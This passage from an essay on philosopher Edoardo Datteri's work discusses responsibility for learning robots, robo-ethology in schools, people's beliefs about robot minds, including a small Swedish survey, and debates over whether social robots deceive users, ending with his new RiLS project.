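As Datteri describes them, neither the Da Vinci nor the Lokomat learns from experience. Many philosophers think the hardest questions about responsibility concern machines that do. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can control it and foresee what it will do. If the machine changes its own behaviour through learning, he argued, there may be nobody with enough control over it to be blamed.

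Datteri's first claim is that existing frameworks settle *most* cases, and he supports it with a robot that a surgeon controls by hand. Matthias thinks ordinary responsibility works for exactly that kind of machine, so the claim does not refute his argument about learning robots. Datteri does not cite Matthias, and it would be unfair to read the paper as a failed reply to him. But it would also be a mistake to cite it as evidence that learning robots pose no special problem.

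His closest collaborator, Tamburrini, had argued that they do pose one. In a 2006 article that Capurro includes in his survey, Dante Marino and Tamburrini examined the limits on predicting and explaining what learning robots will do, and what those limits mean for moral responsibility and legal liability. They developed the point with Matteo Santoro in a 2007 article that Datteri does cite. A robot that learns from examples can succeed only by relying on background hypotheses, which are conjectures. If they are false where the robot is working, it may make harmful errors that its designers did not foresee.

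Datteri uses the same idea in a note on how the Lokomat might learn. He imagines a therapist moving the robotic frame together with the patient's legs while the system, perhaps using neural networks, learns to reproduce the pattern. He argues that copying an expert in this way would not avoid the need for a theory of rehabilitation, because the outcome would still depend on assumptions, often implicit, about which behaviour is the right one to learn.

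Any set of examples is compatible with many rules. Suppose the therapist slows the left leg whenever the patient tires, and the patient always tires after ten minutes. The system might learn to slow the leg when the patient tires or to slow it after ten minutes, since both rules fit the demonstrations equally well. The design of the system has to favour one of them, and it may favour the wrong one for the next patient.

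The note makes the responsibility gap look narrower in one respect. People choose the training examples and the learning method, and they can be asked to justify those choices, so a learning machine is not simply beyond its makers' control. But some of the assumptions behind those choices are implicit, and a designer may not know she has made them. If she took every reasonable precaution and the robot still learned something dangerous, it seems unfair to blame her. Matthias could accept everything in Datteri's note and reply that he had this case in mind.

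Compensation is easier to settle than blame because the law can require a manufacturer to pay for an injury without proof that anyone there behaved badly, as it has long done with other defective products. The European Union has extended this approach in a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. They can also presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that was meant to help victims who had to prove somebody's fault.

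These rules partly support Datteri's confidence in existing legal concepts, since legislators had to adapt product liability but did not invent a new kind of responsibility for machines. Compensating victims does not settle who is to blame, however, and philosophers still disagree about that. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that new technology creates no responsibility gap, because our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with it. In the same year, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that there are four gaps with different causes, including gaps in culpability and public accountability. On their view, a law that ensures compensation could leave several of these gaps open.

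For machines that learn, Datteri's third claim may be more useful than his first. A learning robot can injure somebody even when no component fails and it does what its designers built it to do. Calling that a malfunction would hide the difficulty. Such an injury looks more like the Lokomat case, where any mistake was in what people assumed about the robot's effects before using it.

### Military robots

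Datteri and Tamburrini also wrote about robots meant for war. Their first piece on the subject, "The impossible invention of robot soldiers" (translated from the Italian), appeared in the newspaper *L'Unità* on 21 February 2005, some months before ETHICBOTS began. Datteri also lists a chapter with Tamburrini, "Robotic weapons and democratic decision-making", in a 2013 German volume on robotics and legislation.

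Tamburrini has since written more on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. He and Viola Schiaffonati contributed a chapter on them to *Automi e persone*. As Fossa and colleagues summarise it, the chapter treats the limits on predicting how such weapons will behave on a changing battlefield as decisive for judging them, and on that basis discusses the demand for meaningful human control over all weapons. Datteri reasons similarly about the Lokomat, where people also have to decide on deployment before they know enough about the effects. A hospital, however, can run a trial first and stop it if patients do badly, which is hardly an option in a war.

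## The RobotiCSS Lab and how people explain robots

People deciding whether to use a robot rely on some idea of how it works and what it will do. At Milano-Bicocca, Datteri has studied these ideas, starting with schoolchildren's explanations of robots.

Much of this research takes place in the RobotiCSS Lab, which Datteri co-founded and which belongs to the university's education department. The lab was active by May 2018, when it helped organise an event in Milan for the fiftieth anniversary of the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Its publications range from the philosophy of brain simulation to a case study of play with a robot on a children's ward.

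The robot on the ward was CoderBot, which Datteri invented with Roberto Previtera for teaching. The university acquired the intellectual property in 2017. Early the next year it ran a successful crowdfunding campaign to improve the interface for programming the robot, and the campaign made the national television news.

From August 2022 to May 2024, Datteri also led a project to develop and test a robotic assistant for autistic people, with funding from the Fondazione Cariplo, a Milan foundation. In related work, he and his colleagues have studied how autistic people ascribe mental states to non-humanoid robots.

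### Robo-ethology in the classroom

In robo-ethology, children start with a robot that already behaves in some way and study it as a biologist would study an animal. They watch it, propose what governs its behaviour and test their proposal. In most other educational robotics, children build and program the robot.

Suppose a wheeled robot turns round whenever it comes near a wall. One child thinks it detects walls, and another thinks it turns every ten seconds and happens to be near a wall each time. They can test this by putting a box in its path. If the robot drives into the box, the first child's hypothesis looks wrong, but the box may be too low for the sensor. The test assumes that the sensor can detect the box, and auxiliary assumptions of this kind also complicated the RoboLobster experiment. At the end, the teacher can show the children the robot's program, which a biologist can't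 do with a lobster.

From 2011 to 2015, Datteri designed and ran robotics workshops in Milan schools, mostly primary schools, to teach abstract reasoning and scientific method. With Luisa Zecca, his most frequent co-author on education, he developed the "game of the scientist". They published an experiment in robo-ethology with primary school children as "The Game of Science" in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Magazine* in 2016. The title of a 2015 Italian paper describes the game as "a robot for learning to explain". In 2021–2022 Datteri brought robo-ethology to a much larger public through five festivals in Lombardy and Piedmont, which presented projects by more than 1,000 children, from nursery to secondary school.

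Attendance shows that schools like the activity, but it isn't evidence that children learn from it. In a 2021 chapter of *Automi e persone*, the textbook edited by Fossa and colleagues, Datteri and Zecca say that asking whether robots help children learn is too abstract to be useful. The answer may depend on the children's age, the robot, the task, and whether the teacher corrects mistakes or helps pupils think them through. A good result in one class may therefore not carry over to the next.

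The game is also useful to a philosopher because children have to put their explanations into words. A child might say that the robot turns because its sensor has detected the wall, or because it is afraid of the wall. Datteri and Zecca wrote about these styles of explanation in 2017. Adults attribute emotions to machines too. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, whose work Datteri wrote about in 2013, imagined very simple vehicles, with sensors wired to motors, that an onlooker would readily describe as fearful or aggressive.

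### Saying and believing

Many people would say that a robot lawnmower "wants" to avoid trees. Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke, who study human-robot interaction at Linköping University in Sweden, distinguish two questions about such people: which mental states they ascribe to the robot (the attribution question) and whether they think it has a mind (the belief question). Thellman and Ziemke say that someone can ascribe a desire to the lawnmower without taking any position on whether the desire is real, and that they know of no evidence that such a position affects how well people predict what a robot will do.

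Datteri (2025), in *Folk-ontological stances towards robots and psychological human likeness*, argues that the two questions are much harder to separate than this suggests. He observes that researchers rarely say what "attributing" a mental state consists in. It cannot be saying a sentence or ticking a box, since a person can stand still and silent while attributing a desire to a robot. He proposes that it is a belief: a person attributes a state to a robot if and only if she believes that the robot is in that state. The rest follows quickly:

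- To attribute a desire to the lawnmower is to believe that it has the desire.
- To believe this is already to take a position on whether the desire is real.
- Therefore nobody can attribute the desire and remain neutral about its reality.

People can *say* that the lawnmower wants something without meaning it literally, but Datteri argues that they cannot believe it non-literally. He calls a person's beliefs about whether a robot really has mental states a folk-ontological stance. "Folk" means that the person holds these beliefs in ordinary life and did not reach them through science or philosophy.

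In his main example, a man called John is with NAO, a small humanoid robot, and says "NAO believes that this is an apple". John might hold any of several stances:

- **Realism.** John believes that NAO really has this belief.
- **Eliminativism.** John believes that NAO does not have it. He may be speaking only to put the idea into somebody else's head.
- **Reductionism.** John does not think NAO has the belief, but he thinks that its object detector has produced the output "apple". This makes his sentence more reasonable than "NAO believes that this is a banana".
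- **Fictionalism.** John is making up a story with a child in which NAO is their friend. He believes only that NAO has the belief *in the story*, much as one believes that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street.
- **Agnosticism.** John has no belief on the matter either way.

The sentence is the same in every case, so it does not show which stance John holds. He could also be an instrumentalist, who decides to assume that NAO has beliefs because the assumption helps him predict what it will do. Datteri treats this stance separately because it is a decision, not a belief. Similarly, a mathematician can accept a premise to see what follows without thinking it true.

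Nearly all of this argument depends on the definition of attribution. Thellman and Ziemke could reply that they use the word more loosely, for whatever the lawnmower's owner does when she explains its swerve by what it "wants". On Datteri's account, if she is only an instrumentalist, she has not attributed anything. That sounds odd, since many psychologists would consider this a standard case of attribution. He acknowledges that others could reject his definition, and challenges them to supply another that keeps the two questions separate. This seems fair, although the dispute is then partly about how to use the word "attribution".

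The distinction between saying and believing holds either way, and it may have practical consequences. Datteri argues that a robot will seem less human-like to someone who is a realist about people's minds but a fictionalist about the robot's. Other researchers have found that how human-like a robot seems affects how people treat it. If Datteri is right, two people who both call a robot "sad" might treat it quite differently. He presents this as a hypothesis for others to test, and the paper contains no experiment.

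### Asking people directly

Datteri then joined Thellman and Ziemke in trying to measure these stances. *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?* (Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study of 66 Swedish readers aged 18 to 60. Participants rated three statements, such as that today's robots "have thoughts and intentions", and chose the one closest to their own view. They then did the same for what robots, including future ones, could have in principle.

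| Stance | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-realist | 47 people (71.2%) | 34 people (51.5%) |
| Agnostic | 16 people (24.2%) | 20 people (30.3%) |
| Realist | 3 people (4.5%) | 12 people (18.2%) |

The anti-realists tended to say that robots only follow programs, or that they lack a biological basis or consciousness. Anti-realism fell and realism rose between the two columns, and both changes were statistically significant. About a quarter of the sample was agnostic even about today's robots, which a yes-or-no question would not have shown.

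Participants next rated a series of claims about thinking, such as whether it requires a nervous system, and answered the question about robots in principle a second time. Of the 34 anti-realists, 31 kept their view, as did 10 of the 12 realists and 19 of the 20 agnostics. Thellman and colleagues take this as a tentative sign that their question measured beliefs, because beliefs tend to resist revision, while people more readily change what they have accepted for the sake of reasoning. But participants may also have repeated their answer from a few minutes earlier to be consistent, or because the claims gave them no new information.

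The study is also in tension with Datteri's own paper, in which he had argued that a questionnaire records what people say, an unreliable guide to what they believe. He had also denied that saying "I don't know" makes somebody an agnostic in his sense, yet the agnostic option in the questionnaire begins with those words. Some of the 16 may have had a belief but felt unsure of it. The sample was small and recruited for convenience, so the percentages can't be generalized to other people. Still, the adults in the study disagreed about robots' minds, and many of them distinguished what robots are now from what they might become.

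A larger project, HERB (Human Explanation of Robotic Behaviour), studies how people explain what robots do. Datteri is its national principal investigator, and its other units are at the University of Florence, Italy's National Research Council and INDIRE, a public institute for research on education. In 2025 he and four colleagues published an exploratory study of how people's explanations of robots are structured. The same team then tested how well language models explain robot behaviour when they can draw on an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they are related. Datteri lists this test among his 2026 conference papers. Studying people's explanations first makes sense, because a model's account of a robot is of little use to someone who cannot follow it. A model trained on human writing may well describe a robot as "wanting" something, too, and the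 listener must then work out how literally to take it.

### Robots in schools

This problem is most pressing with children, because a school may introduce them to a robot before they have settled views about what it is. In their 2021 chapter, Datteri and Zecca place such robots in a long history of teaching machines. In 1924, the psychologist Sidney Pressey presented a device that displayed multiple-choice questions and dispensed a sweet after enough correct answers.

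Datteri and Zecca discuss three scenarios. The first is ordinary educational robotics, in which pupils assemble a robot from a kit and program it to follow a line on the classroom floor. In the second, a humanoid robot replaces the teacher. It reads out a text about levers, asks questions, says "Well done!" or "Wrong!", and tells noisy children to be quiet, while an operator in another room controls some of its behaviour. In the third, two companion robots stand in the corridor of a Japanese primary school, recognise children by electronic tags, invite them to hug, and chat in simple English. They based the last two scenarios on real experiments with robots called SAYA and ROBOVIE, but regarded neither scenario as part of everyday schooling.

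Data protection is fairly easy in the first scenario. Few kits can record or transmit information about children, and teachers can usually switch such functions off without spoiling the lesson. They can't do this with a robot teacher or companion, which needs to recognise children and interpret their reactions to do its job. Making the robot a better teacher therefore tends to make the privacy problem worse.

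The most ambitious use of robots is to hand teaching over to them. Datteri and Zecca point out that a good teacher constantly adjusts her words, tone and expression to pupils' reactions, and has to judge how they take her feedback. In 2021 they thought these skills were probably beyond existing and foreseeable AI. Conversational AI has advanced so much since then that this forecast looks doubtful, at least for spoken explanation. Their advice on evaluation, which has held up better, is to compare a robot's skills with those of a good teacher as well as measuring what pupils learn in an experiment, because a class can do well on a test about levers even if its teacher would be hopeless at running a discussion.

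The remaining worry is that children will credit robots with minds and feelings they do not have. Datteri and Zecca see reasons to be cautious about this worry. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget proposed that young children treat many lifeless objects as alive and conscious, so the tendency may come more from the child than from anything the manufacturer did. The child may also be pretending, as with a doll. And calling the attribution false requires a criterion for deciding what has a mind, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

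They still think the consequences could be bad. Adults who overrate a robot may leave it to do tasks it cannot do, such as managing how children behave towards each other, and pupils may trust its wrong answers. They also take seriously a warning from Noel and Amanda Sharkey, who write on the ethics of robots, that a small child could become attached to a robot that responds erratically, and that this could affect the child much as a carer who misreads the child would.

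The makers of one robot for three-year-olds, KindSAR, tried to prevent attachment by having it say repeatedly that it was a robot. Datteri and Zecca consider this a poor remedy because it doesn't change the appearance and movement that encourage children to attribute a mind to the robot, and because a machine that talks about what it is might seem self-aware. They prefer adult supervision and teaching both children and adults how the robot works. Robo-ethology could be one way to teach this, although they do not propose it in that discussion.

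### Make-believe and deception

If a person who talks to a robot is only playing along, the robot's makers do not seem to have deceived her. Datteri developed this idea with G. Pisaneschi in a 2024 paper whose title translates as "Human-robot interaction as a game of make-believe". The psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer had recently proposed a theory of this kind, which Datteri classes as fictionalist. A child who says that a toy block is a marble's son has no false beliefs about the block or the marble. Likewise, someone who comforts a "sad" robot may believe only that it is sad in the game. The philosopher Johanna Seibt, however, denies that interactions with robots can be treated as fictional social interactions.

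*Are social robots inherently deceptive?* (Ciardo, Bolis and colleagues, 2026), which Datteri co-authored, addresses deception more directly. It starts from Tamburrini's concern that people may rely too much on robot companions, or become attached to them, because they overestimate what the robots can think and feel. Its working definition is that deception arises from a mismatch between an ordinary person's model of a robot and a scientific one at a particular level of analysis. The level matters because a description can match the scientific model at one level but not at another. For example, "It remembers where the ball is" may match a computer scientist's description of stored coordinates, though no engineer would find a memory of a ball by inspecting the wiring.

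They also ran an exploratory study with a robot that was neither social nor humanoid, using an adapted psychological test. The results provisionally suggest that people easily attribute mental states to such a robot, including false beliefs, even without being told a misleading story about it. This makes it harder to explain the whole effect by a social robot's face and voice.

The finding is hard to reconcile with the Swedish pilot, in which only three of 66 people thought that today's robots have thoughts and intentions. If attributing a belief to a robot means really believing that it has one, as Datteri holds, the two studies seem to conflict. The most likely explanation is that they measured different things. Suppose somebody moves a ball, and a person predicts that a robot will look for it where the robot last detected it. That person may think that the robot has a false belief, or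 only that its stored coordinates are out of date. Ciardo and colleagues themselves say that such results need careful scrutiny.

Many researchers think this caution misses what is wrong with social robots. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) call it "inherently deceptive" for a system to claim intentions and express emotions in the first person, since it cannot have them. Sharkey and Sharkey's *We need to talk about deception in social robotics* (2021) cites several authors who hold that building social robots often involves deception. Others, such as Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, consider a robot's design deceptive only if it makes people think the robot is a real human or animal, which rarely happens.

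That standard looks too demanding. A person can know that a robot is a machine and still wrongly believe that it is pleased to see her. Designers know about this tendency and choose eye contact, names and facial expressions that encourage it. Fossa (2024), in *Etica dell'inganno e intelligenza artificiale*, describes deception as an opportunity that designers widely exploit to make robots seem like social actors. It is not much of a defence to say that the tendency comes from the user's own mind, since a confidence trickster also relies on dispositions that his victims already have. Make-believe is a good defence when both sides know they are pretending, but a three-year-old or a person with dementia may not know this, and a company that profits from the attachment has little reason to explain it.

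Datteri's working definition can accommodate much of this, because a mismatch can exist whatever the designer intended. But it is also too broad. Someone who thinks a vacuum cleaner steers by camera when it uses a laser has a mistaken model of it, but nobody would accuse the manufacturer of deceiving her. To separate deception from ordinary ignorance, the definition would also have to specify who caused the mistake, who gains from it, or whether it harms the user. The critics supply these criteria. Their case is convincing for robots that tell small children they have feelings, but weaker as a claim about every social robot, since most of the adults in the pilot did not think robots have thoughts or intentions.

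### Robots in the Life Sciences

Datteri's newest project, the state-funded RiLS (2026–2031), returns to robots as scientific instruments. The RobotiCSS Lab plans to study how scientists now use robots in experiments, including for automated measurement in places people cannot reach, a use that has had little part in his earlier work.

In RiLS, philosophers will work within scientific case studies alongside researchers whom the project recruits, an approach the lab describes as "in vivo". Philosophers usually analyse experiments after publication, as Datteri did with the lobsters and starlings. A philosopher who spots a doubtful assumption while an experiment is under way could ask for another control. The lab planned to hire its first postdoctoral researchers in philosophy of science and biorobotics in 2026.
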